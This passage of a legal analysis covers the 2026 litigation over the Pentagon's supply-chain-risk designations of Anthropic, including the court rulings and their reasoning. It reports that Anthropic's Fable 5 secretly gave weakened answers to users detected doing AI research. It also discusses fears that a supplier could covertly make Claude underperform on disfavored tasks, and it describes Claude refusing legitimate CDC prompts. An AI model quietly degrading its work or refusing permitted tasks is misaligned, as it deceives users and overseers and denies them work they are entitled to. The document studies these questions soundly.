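This was a significant retreat, because the government gave up the most alarming part of its case once it received a factual answer. But it had raised the remaining part earlier. Michael had raised secret changes "in advance" in his memorandum, and the officials who recommended the designation on March 3 had cited Anthropic's "ability and necessity to continuously update" its product. In Washington, the government continued to argue both points, and Michael's April declaration there covered influence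 both before and after delivery.

In March, government lawyers wrote that the government would not have taken the challenged actions if Anthropic had accepted the all lawful uses clause. Later they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments" regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If that was the danger, accepting the clause would not have removed it. Anthropic argued similarly in April that the choice between the two contract terms did not affect any of the technical risks the Pentagon listed.

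The government could reply that signing would have shown that Anthropic was cooperative, but the designation would then depend on a judgment of the company's character, with very little technical evidence behind it.

### Whether Anthropic deserved less trust than other suppliers

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic has no kill switch. Nobody can fully inspect a modern AI model, and tests may miss a behavior that someone has deliberately hidden, so the military has to rely partly on the supplier's good faith. Most suppliers have no strong views about how the Pentagon uses their products. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that certain lawful uses were wrong or unsafe and that it would rather lose the contract than permit them. It therefore had more reason than most suppliers to build its views into the next version of Claude. A mistake could kill soldiers, and both statutes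 let the Pentagon act on a risk before any harm occurs.

Anthropic replied that all large language models are opaque and that any developer could plant a hidden behavior in one. The government had also cited Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, but other leading AI companies employ them too. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that most technology vendors could presumably slip an unwanted function into an update. It thought that if this possibility plus some distrust were enough to justify a designation, Section 3252 would hardly limit the secretary.

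The reply shows that Claude is no more dangerous as a technology than its competitors, which the government eventually conceded. It does not fully answer the point about trust, because a customer has more reason to worry about a supplier that bears a grudge than about others with the same abilities. The government needed evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to misuse those abilities.

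Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, stayed in the supply chain and done its damage quietly. This is persuasive against the idea that Anthropic was a spy or an enemy, but less so against the milder worry that a company might argue openly, lose, and then act on its convictions in private. Still, Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which would be a strange offer from a company that wanted to control military operations from the inside.

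The dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so Anthropic's most obvious motive for altering Claude would have been to make it refuse those tasks. Testers would probably notice the refusals the first time they tried such a task. A hidden flaw in permitted work, such as the miscounted ships, would be much harder to find, but nothing in the dispute suggests that Anthropic wanted to spoil work it had agreed to support.

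An alteration between these two extremes is more troubling. A supplier could make its model do a disfavored task slightly badly instead of refusing it, and testers might blame the limits of the technology. Anthropic did something similar in a commercial product in June 2026. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter article critical of the company, Anthropic's new model Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to users whom the company detected doing research on language models. Anthropic did not tell those users, and it reversed the policy after a backlash.

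This is better evidence for the government's fear than anything in Michael's memorandum, because it shows that Anthropic was willing to secretly degrade a product for a purpose it considered important. But it happened three months after the designations, so Hegseth could not have relied on it. The situation was also different. The article describes a general product and doesn't mention Claude Gov, and degrading a military customer's work would have had far more serious consequences than inconveniencing AI researchers.

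### The incidents the government cited

The government's briefs referred repeatedly to a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. The administrative record contains no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

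The incident shows that Anthropic's choices in training and safeguards can hinder legitimate government work. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly and to demand a version suited to the customer. But the incident is weak evidence of a plan to sabotage, because users could see the refusals and Anthropic helped remove them.

The claim that Anthropic questioned a military operation is harder to assess. In his March 17 declaration, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the question in a comment to a company that supplies software for military operations. He gave a fuller account on a podcast described by Ma (2026). He recalled that Anthropic had approached Palantir after the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Palantir is the defense software company through which the Pentagon used Claude. Michael also said that the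 Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic had shocked him.

The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, had a moral or legal objection, or had another concern. Michael did not claim that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it, and the government has not disputed this. The question might still have alarmed a military planner, because a supplier that asks about one operation may object to the next, and a commander who depends on its software would want to know that beforehand. This is a good reason to find a second supplier, but asking a question is very different from sabotage.

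The third incident concerned a telephone call. By Michael's account of the December 4 meeting, the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic to get an exception to a red line. He later explained that this was what he had meant by an "approval role." If Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon would have had to either obey the contract or breach it, but Claude would have kept working in both cases.

After the designations, the government added to its evidence a message that Amodei reportedly sent to employees on February 27. In it he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of spreading "straight up lies" and dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." A news site published the message on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, and nothing suggests that Hegseth knew about it when he signed. The message shows how bad relations had become, but it contains no hint that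 Anthropic intended to tamper with Claude.

### The "very close" email and Mythos

Two of the government's actions fit badly with its description of Anthropic as a hostile party. The first was Michael's "very close" email of March 4, sent two days after he finished his memorandum. In its later briefs, the government argued that this supported its case, because the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public if the designation had been a punishment for speech.

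The argument somewhat weakens the claim of retaliation, though officials can punish a company and still want its product. It does not explain why the Pentagon would want more software from a company it suspected of sabotage.

Second, the government took an interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed further cooperation on April 17. According to news reports from about that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were beginning to deploy it.

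The NSA's involvement is striking because the agency is part of the Pentagon and handles some of the country's most sensitive information. The government gave the California court no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

One possible explanation is that an engineer can check whether a flaw reported by a model exists before acting on the report, while a commander who uses a model during a battle may have no time to check its output. Officials may also have decided that Mythos was too useful to ignore, whatever they thought of Anthropic. The cooperation began weeks after Hegseth signed the determinations, so it is only indirect evidence of what he believed on March 3. But the cooperation makes it harder to believe that the whole government regarded Anthropic as an enemy that might sabotage its own software.

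### The first two rulings

On March 26 the California court issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation until the court could decide the case. The judge found that Anthropic would probably show that the government had retaliated against its speech, denied it due process and misused the statute. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur.

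The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask the appeals court for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. In their *Order* (2026), they decided the request by comparing the harm to each side, without addressing whether the designation was lawful.

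The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought the harm was mainly financial and its size uncertain. They noted that Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that the publicity seemed to have brought the company new customers. They also found that Anthropic had not shown that the designation was deterring it from speaking during the case.

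On the other side, the judges saw a military that would have to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" in the middle of a conflict. They mentioned that Anthropic had ruled out uses the Pentagon considered essential, that Claude has built-in safeguards and needs regular updates, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about a military use. They also cited the collapse in relations, quoting Amodei's "straight up lies" remark as a public statement. In the California record, the phrase appears in the message to employees that a news site published.

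These reasons explain why a court might hesitate to make an unwilling customer and supplier work together during a war, but they do not amount to a finding that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. Anthropic said it was not asking the court to make the two work together, but the D.C. Circuit thought a stay would in practice have kept Claude in military use for longer, directly or through contractors.

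Under the two orders, the Pentagon could not enforce its Section 3252 designation of Anthropic, but the Section 4713 designation, which covered more of its purchases, stayed in force.

### The argument on May 19

The D.C. Circuit expedited the case and told both sides to answer three questions. Two were about the court's power to hear the case, including whether the Pentagon had taken any specific procurement action against Anthropic. The third was whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered." That question covered both the interference the Pentagon first feared and the altered versions it emphasized later.

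Anthropic answered in April that it had no influence after deployment and that the government could test everything beforehand. In its May 6 brief, the government argued that Hegseth had acted well within the discretion the statute gave him and denied that he had retaliated against the company, according to Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*.

The judges seemed skeptical of Anthropic's case at the May 19 argument, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They asked both sides whether the Pentagon had a less intrusive way to end the relationship. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could simply not buy Claude if the product did not meet its needs. Dunbar argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for such an alternative before attaching a damaging label usually reserved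 for companies from adversary countries.

That answer works well for the Pentagon's direct contracts with Anthropic but is less complete for copies of Claude inside other companies' products. The government relied on this difficulty in its later California briefs, arguing that ordinary procurement powers would not sufficiently address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum.

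## August 2026: a California court sets aside the Section 3252 designation

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Section 3252 designation was unlawful. She had temporarily blocked it in March. She decided the case by summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the two sides do not genuinely dispute any fact that could change the outcome. The ruling also covered the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. It did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit can review.

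The ruling was expected. At a hearing on July 30, Lin said the government's evidence had not improved since March and had, if anything, got worse, according to Parloff's (2026) live account of the hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. She found several separate faults in the designation. Any one of them could have been enough to rule it unlawful, so the government would have to overcome them all on appeal.

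### What counts as a supply chain risk

The government offered two versions of its argument that Anthropic met the definition in Section 3252. In his March memorandum, Michael treated the usage restrictions themselves as the risk, because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto." In court, the government relied more on the prediction that a company that had publicly attacked the Pentagon and questioned a military use of its product might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way in negotiations.

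Lin rejected the first version based on the definition's wording. She read its list of sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." The Senate committee's 2010 report supported her reading, because the committee was concerned about malicious code and hidden defects.

The distinction between covert and overt acts is useful shorthand, but it cannot be the whole test. A supplier that publicly announced it would plant a fault in its next release would still pose a risk of sabotage to the Pentagon. Anthropic's restrictions fall outside the definition because a contract term does not interfere with a system. Claude runs the same way whether or not the contract forbids a particular use.

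On the second version, Lin found that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from open disagreement to secret sabotage. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic had technical abilities that other AI developers lacked, so the only thing that set the company apart was the Pentagon's distrust of it.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, accepted that the Pentagon needed specific facts, not distrust alone. He argued that those facts carried more weight with AI than with ordinary equipment. A buyer can take a rifle apart to check it, he said, but cannot do the same with a model, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. Lin asked whether drones were so different, since any shipment might contain new software.

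According to Parloff, Harlow relied on four facts. Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses, one of its executives had questioned a use of Claude during an operation, the company had publicly disclosed the negotiations, and Amodei had sent employees a hostile message. Harlow found the executive's question especially telling because, in his view, a supplier should not ask how the military uses its product. He said the question had also worried the prime contractor, but the record still did not show what the executive had asked.

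Lin's broader objection, as in March, was that a test based on trust would remove the limits in the statute. If the secretary could designate any vendor he found too difficult or arrogant to trust, the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk" would mean little. He could also avoid the debarment rules, which require notice and evidence. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms."

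The government asked for the greatest possible deference, arguing that predicting supply chain risk is part of the Pentagon's expertise. Lin replied that even with that deference, the Pentagon would need some articulable reason to expect a covert act.

The Pentagon can still consider a supplier's character under this reading. For example, if a company had lied about a hidden function in an earlier product, that would be a good reason to fear another hidden function. Lin also did not hold that an "adversary" must be foreign, so the Pentagon could still designate an American company with better evidence.

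### The missing steps

Lin also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, as Section 3252 requires. Hegseth had stated in signed documents that none were reasonably available. Michael later added in a sworn declaration that the Pentagon had considered whether anything less than exclusion and removal would work.

Lin called Hegseth's statements "boilerplate." No document in the administrative record discussed alternatives, and neither did the six identical notices Hegseth had sent to congressional committees, even though the notices were required to. Lin inferred that he had stated the required conclusion without doing the analysis behind it.

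The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, because Michael had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. He did not claim that the under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon had amended the rule. Lin pointed out that Michael was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the same time. That made him a poor substitute, because he had spent three months trying to win a concession from the company and then had to judge whether its refusal showed hostility.

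The government argued that any procedural errors were harmless, writing in its brief that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." Under Ninth Circuit precedent, however, an agency's procedural error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure used or the substance of the decision. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information. She gave little weight to Congress's failure to ask for more information, because nobody knew what Congress would have done if it had received the required discussion.

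The harmless error argument was risky for the government in any case, because the more firmly Hegseth had made up his mind beforehand, the harder it was to believe that he had weighed the alternatives as Congress required.

### A decision before the analysis

Courts also set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious," such as those in which the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Lin found both faults, and she found that the Pentagon's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

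Michael signed his risk analysis one business day after Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and Hegseth made the formal designation the next day. The government answered that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process begins, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022). But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied. Lin also noted that federal agencies had worked with Anthropic for years before February 27 without documenting a supply chain concern.

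She compared the case with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the record. As further evidence of pretext, she cited the change in the government's account of the danger, from interference during an operation to tampering with new versions.

The sequence of events is better evidence than the government's changing account. The government dropped part of its argument after Anthropic explained how its models work, as an agency should when a claim turns out to be wrong. It is harder to explain why Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to "designate" Anthropic, rather than consider doing so, before anyone had written an analysis. Michael may have formed his view of the risk during the negotiations, but an earlier document would then probably show some trace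 of it.

Lin also admitted Michael's "very close" email of March 4 as evidence. The email was not in the administrative record, but courts can look outside the record when there are signs of bad faith. Lin wrote that she would have reached the same result without the email.

### The ban on contractors

Having conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no statutory basis, the government argued that only the formal designation had legal consequences.

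A court can review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if the action is final. Lin held that the ban was final even though Hegseth had announced it on social media. He headed the department, had made the ban effective immediately, and had never withdrawn it. Since nobody defended the ban as lawful, Anthropic won this claim.

She thought it was a "close call" whether Hegseth's instruction in the same post to designate Anthropic was also final. She did not decide that question, because the designation was unlawful whether the instruction was a separate action or the first step in the formal process.

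### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The burden then shifted to the government to prove that it would have, and not merely could have, taken the same actions without any wish to retaliate.

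Lin rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a contract disagreement and no speech. The Supreme Court held in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about public employees' unions, that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had been arguing in public about how far the government should go in using advanced AI, a larger subject than the terms of one contract.

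The free speech organization FIRE (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that Claude's design and safeguards are protected expression. On that theory, the demand to remove the safeguards would raise a First Amendment problem even if Anthropic had never spoken to the press. Lin relied on Anthropic's statements about its limits and did not decide whether an AI model's design is speech.

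The government did not dispute that its actions could discourage speech. As evidence of motive, Lin cited Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and the president's description of Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." In his memorandum, Michael said one reason for distrusting Anthropic was that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon.

The government replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing distrust, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government announced its measures the day after Amodei published his refusal.

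This timing proves less than it seems to. Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline three days earlier, before Amodei's statement, and he had demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, not that it stop speaking publicly. Lin also thought the government had conceded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing, because the government now feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. That is a lot to infer from a sentence about technical risk. In March, government lawyers had written that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed.

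Michael's memorandum is much harder for the government to explain. The government had to prove that Anthropic's speech made no difference, but the memorandum, its only analysis from the time, listed Anthropic's behavior in the press among the things that raised the risk.

### The balancing test for contractors

The government also asked for a more lenient test. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher fired for criticizing a school board in a newspaper, the Supreme Court weighed the employee's right to speak against the government's interests as an employer. The Court later extended this test to government contractors in *Umbehr*, the case of the Kansas trash hauler.

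Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond managing its contracts and had used sovereign power. It had barred Anthropic from work with every agency, tried to cut off its private business with defense contractors, and made a public example of it to deter others. According to Parloff, Harlow conceded at the hearing that threatening companies for doing unrelated business with Anthropic would look more like regulation than contracting.

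Much depends on whether a court considers the government's actions together. Harlow argued that the president and Hegseth had acted under separate powers. Taken alone, the March 3 designation excluded Anthropic from certain contracts and subcontracts, and that is much closer to the kind of decision *Umbehr* covers. Lin considered the measures as a whole and wrote that the government had conceded she should.

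She applied the balancing test anyway and reached the same result. She found that the government had a compelling interest in national security but no evidence that measures this broad would serve it. The government's conduct also undercut its claim that they would. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating, and the White House had later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

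Lin also distinguished *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a union's claim that an executive order was retaliatory. There the hostile remarks appeared in a separate sheet of talking points, and the order had a legitimate basis in national security. In Anthropic's case, the president's and Hegseth's orders themselves contained the hostile language. The distinction is persuasive for those two orders, but for the designation it depends more on the memorandum, because the formal letters of March 3 used dry statutory language.

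The government's position could have applied well beyond Anthropic. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, Harlow would not answer yes or no.

### Lack of notice

On due process, the government argued first that Anthropic had lost nothing the Constitution protects. It cited the company's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation, and noted that some agencies had been slow to comply with the president's order. Lin gave the revenue figures little weight because they came from the months after she had blocked the measures. She held, following the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai* ruling, that Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to be considered for government work, regardless of how quickly each agency complied.

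The government's second argument was that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or sue afterwards. A later remedy can be enough in an emergency. If the government warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its money, for example, the group could move it. But the Pentagon had shown no comparable urgency. It decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have refused any new version while it heard Anthropic's side.

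Lin thought a hearing would have been especially useful because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake quickly, but it did not see the reasons for the designation until after it sued.

Finally, the government relied on the part of Section 3252 that lets the secretary limit disclosure. Lin replied that complying with a statute does not excuse an agency from following the Constitution. Secrecy could not have been a serious obstacle, because the government later filed the whole administrative record publicly.

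The judge left Section 3252 itself in force. She expected that the Pentagon could often use it lawfully without warning, either because the case was urgent or because the target was a foreign actor without due process rights. Her holding applies to a domestic company with substantial federal business when the government has shown no urgency.

### What Anthropic lost

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order all agencies to stop using its products. She reasoned that Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked any constitutional authority of his own. She considered the retaliatory purpose of his order under the First Amendment instead.

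Anthropic also sued many agencies under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. The government called the agencies' decisions ordinary "IT housekeeping." Lin disagreed about the agencies that had issued final orders to drop Anthropic, but ruled for those that had taken only interim steps.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Anthropic won, except against agencies that had taken no part |
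| Lack of notice | Anthropic won, with the same exception |
| Designation and contractor ban violated the Administrative Procedure Act | Anthropic won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
| Agency orders lacked legal authority | Anthropic won against the Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency; it lost against Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA |
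| President exceeded his powers | Anthropic lost |

The agencies that had taken no part were the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against them.

### Relief and the Pentagon's remaining freedom

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, an order setting aside the designation and the contractor ban, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact terms to a separate order.

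The government had asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon but leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. At the hearing, Harlow said the Pentagon would probably fix any procedural problems and reach the same decision. Lin refused, writing that the errors in *Hesai* were only procedural, whereas Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition, a problem that correcting the procedure could not fix. The measures had also been blocked for five months, and the government had not shown that this caused any harm.

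She added an injunction because setting aside the designation would not stop agencies from carrying out the president's order again. She also refused to delay the injunction for seven days.

The ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and it was already switching suppliers. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete, with OpenAI and Google models taking over on classified networks. MeriTalk gives the removal deadline as September 29, four weeks later than the date set by the March removal memorandum. September 29 is 180 days after April 2, when the preliminary injunction took effect, so the Pentagon may have restarted the 180-day period then.

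Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told the court in July that most other agencies were still working with the company and that two had paused their contracts.

### Whether the government has appealed

The day after the ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. There seems to be no public report that it has. The government normally has 60 days after a judgment to appeal. That period would have ended in late October, although some later motions can extend it.

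The Ninth Circuit agreed to pause the government's separate appeal from the March injunction because the D.C. Circuit's decision might narrow the issues, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). A final judgment usually makes an appeal from a preliminary injunction moot, so the government would probably need a new appeal to undo the August ruling.

By September 3, Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that the California ruling should carry weight there, and the government had urged the judges to reject that argument (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*).

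### The criticism that the ruling undervalues uncertainty

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, responded the day after the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that courts should review national security claims, but argued that she had given too little weight to "operational uncertainty." He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." In his view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk "even without an intent to sabotage."

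Thayer is right that an honest supplier can still be a bad choice for the military. A commander who has to wonder whether a contract allows an urgent use has a real problem, even if the software works perfectly. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still require every new contract to allow all lawful uses, and it can stop buying from any company that refuses.

The criticism also does not explain how Section 3252 could cover an honest supplier. Congress used the words "adversary," "sabotage" and "subvert" when it could have let the secretary exclude any company whose terms make military planning difficult. If the supplier does not intend sabotage, the Pentagon would have to argue that openly enforcing a contract is a form of subversion, or that somebody else might tamper with the product.

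Ordinary procurement powers work less well when Claude is inside another company's product, and Lin's answer to this problem is the weakest part of her ruling. She cited the rule that restricts subcontracts with debarred companies, but it applies only after an agency has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar the company. Anthropic's refusal to change its terms would not have been a good reason for any of those steps. The Pentagon would instead have had to change its contracts with other companies one at a time.

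Still, this gap does not justify the designation. Michael's memorandum did not mention subcontractors, and courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. A Section 3252 exclusion would not have removed the installed software either, so the Pentagon would have had to change many of the same contracts. It could have explained to Congress why ordinary powers were too slow for subcontractors, which would have been a serious argument about less intrusive measures, but it would still have needed evidence that someone might sabotage Claude.

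## September 2026: a Washington appeals court upholds the Section 4713 designation

On September 25, 2026, about four weeks after the California ruling, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's broader designation of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges' remarks at the May argument had suggested this split. Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg reported. Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach," according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One brief supported the government, from a fellow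 at the America First Policy Institute.

Anthropic argued that its exclusion was arbitrary, went beyond Section 4713 and violated the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected all three arguments in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), so the designation stayed in force. Judge Henderson thought Section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the other two arguments.

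### Whether the court could review the designation

In April the judges had asked whether the Pentagon had taken a procurement action against Anthropic that they could review, or had only made a finding that would allow one.

The court ended the case by denying Anthropic's petitions rather than dismissing them. A federal court needs jurisdiction to rule on the merits, so the majority evidently thought it could hear the case. Katsas described the secretary's written determination as the step that makes the rest possible, because it specifies a class of procurement actions, all of which the agency may then take. The Pentagon had also acted on its determination by then, canceling its contracts with Anthropic, beginning to remove Claude, and prohibiting other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic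 PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that sues before the agency acts on a determination may still have to argue about jurisdiction.

The court decided two petitions together. Anthropic filed the first, No. 26-1049, in March against the original determination. The second, No. 26-1162, challenged Hegseth's June 3 decision to reaffirm that determination after reading the company's response. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) called the second petition "protective," meaning that Anthropic filed it as a precaution.

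The precaution made sense because, under D.C. Circuit case law, a party that asks an agency to reconsider a decision generally cannot sue over that decision until the agency answers. A suit filed too early can fail even if the agency later denies the request. If the court had applied that rule, Anthropic might have learned in September that its March petition was premature, after the 60 days for challenging the June decision had run out.

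The court consolidated the cases on June 24, with the government's consent, and took further briefs until August 3. Henderson would not have asked for the extra briefs. The June decision also helped the government, because the majority could now treat Anthropic as having had a chance to answer the Pentagon's case and having failed to persuade the Pentagon.

### How far the judges deferred

The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved "assessments of national security," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

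This deference applies to predictions and choices, such as how likely a new version of Claude is to refuse a task and how much delay the military can accept, but not to the meaning of a statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves even when the agency in charge prefers another reading. The majority did work through the definition of supply chain risk in detail.

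The court's deference matters more, though, when the definition of a supply chain risk is broad. If the definition requires deceit, the government needs some evidence that the supplier might deceive it. Without that requirement, the government only has to predict that the supplier will keep doing what it already does openly, and a court that defers to such predictions will rarely find one unreasonable.

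### The meaning of "manipulate" and "deny"

Section 4713's definition of supply chain risk starts with sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, and ends with the catch-all "otherwise manipulate." One of the harms it lists is to "deny" a product's function. Anthropic had argued in March that the definition required ill intent because Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors. It described itself as an American company without ties to foreign adversaries.

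The majority instead used dictionary definitions for two of the verbs, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow." Neither definition implies a bad motive or secrecy, and the majority concluded that the neighboring verbs did not add that implication.

With those meanings, the definition easily fits Anthropic, which is a person in the legal sense. When Anthropic trains a new version of Claude, it skillfully arranges the product's design. Some of that training makes the model decline certain tasks, which means not allowing the customer to use those functions. There is therefore a risk that a person will manipulate the design of an information technology product so as to deny its function.

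The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" and did not have to find that the company was hostile. It held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned news report that quotes the opinion at length.

The Pentagon described its victory more broadly. Hegseth wrote "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk," and his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling does validate the exclusion, but the majority's reading made it unnecessary to decide whether the Pentagon was right in March that Claude was a black box controlled by "a hostile party."

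### The evidence the majority called ample

The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems created a national security risk. It relied on three main facts. Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks "on more than one occasion." And a recent dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

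The first fact is undisputed. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a "constitution," a document of general principles. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, said this training teaches Claude to balance helpfulness against harm and to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom." Amodei has written that it gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality."

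These statements help the government more than they might seem to. The two limits in dispute, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. That leaves a gap in the majority's reasoning, because a contract term does not change a product's design. But a model trained to value privacy might hesitate to search through Americans' messages whether or not a contract forbids it. A model that applies general principles is also harder for a customer to predict and plan around than one that refuses a known list of tasks.

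Even so, the majority could have asked how much of this training affected the version the Pentagon used. The refusals the government cited in California came from the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. Those refusals are some evidence about how Claude Gov might behave, but the Pentagon had tested and used Claude Gov itself and could have reported any similar problems.

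The claim about the military operation is the most doubtful of the three facts. Katsas described a dispute over "whether the contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude" during the operation. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael had written that an executive's question to a contractor "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but press reports it had put into the record itself weakened its position. Those reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

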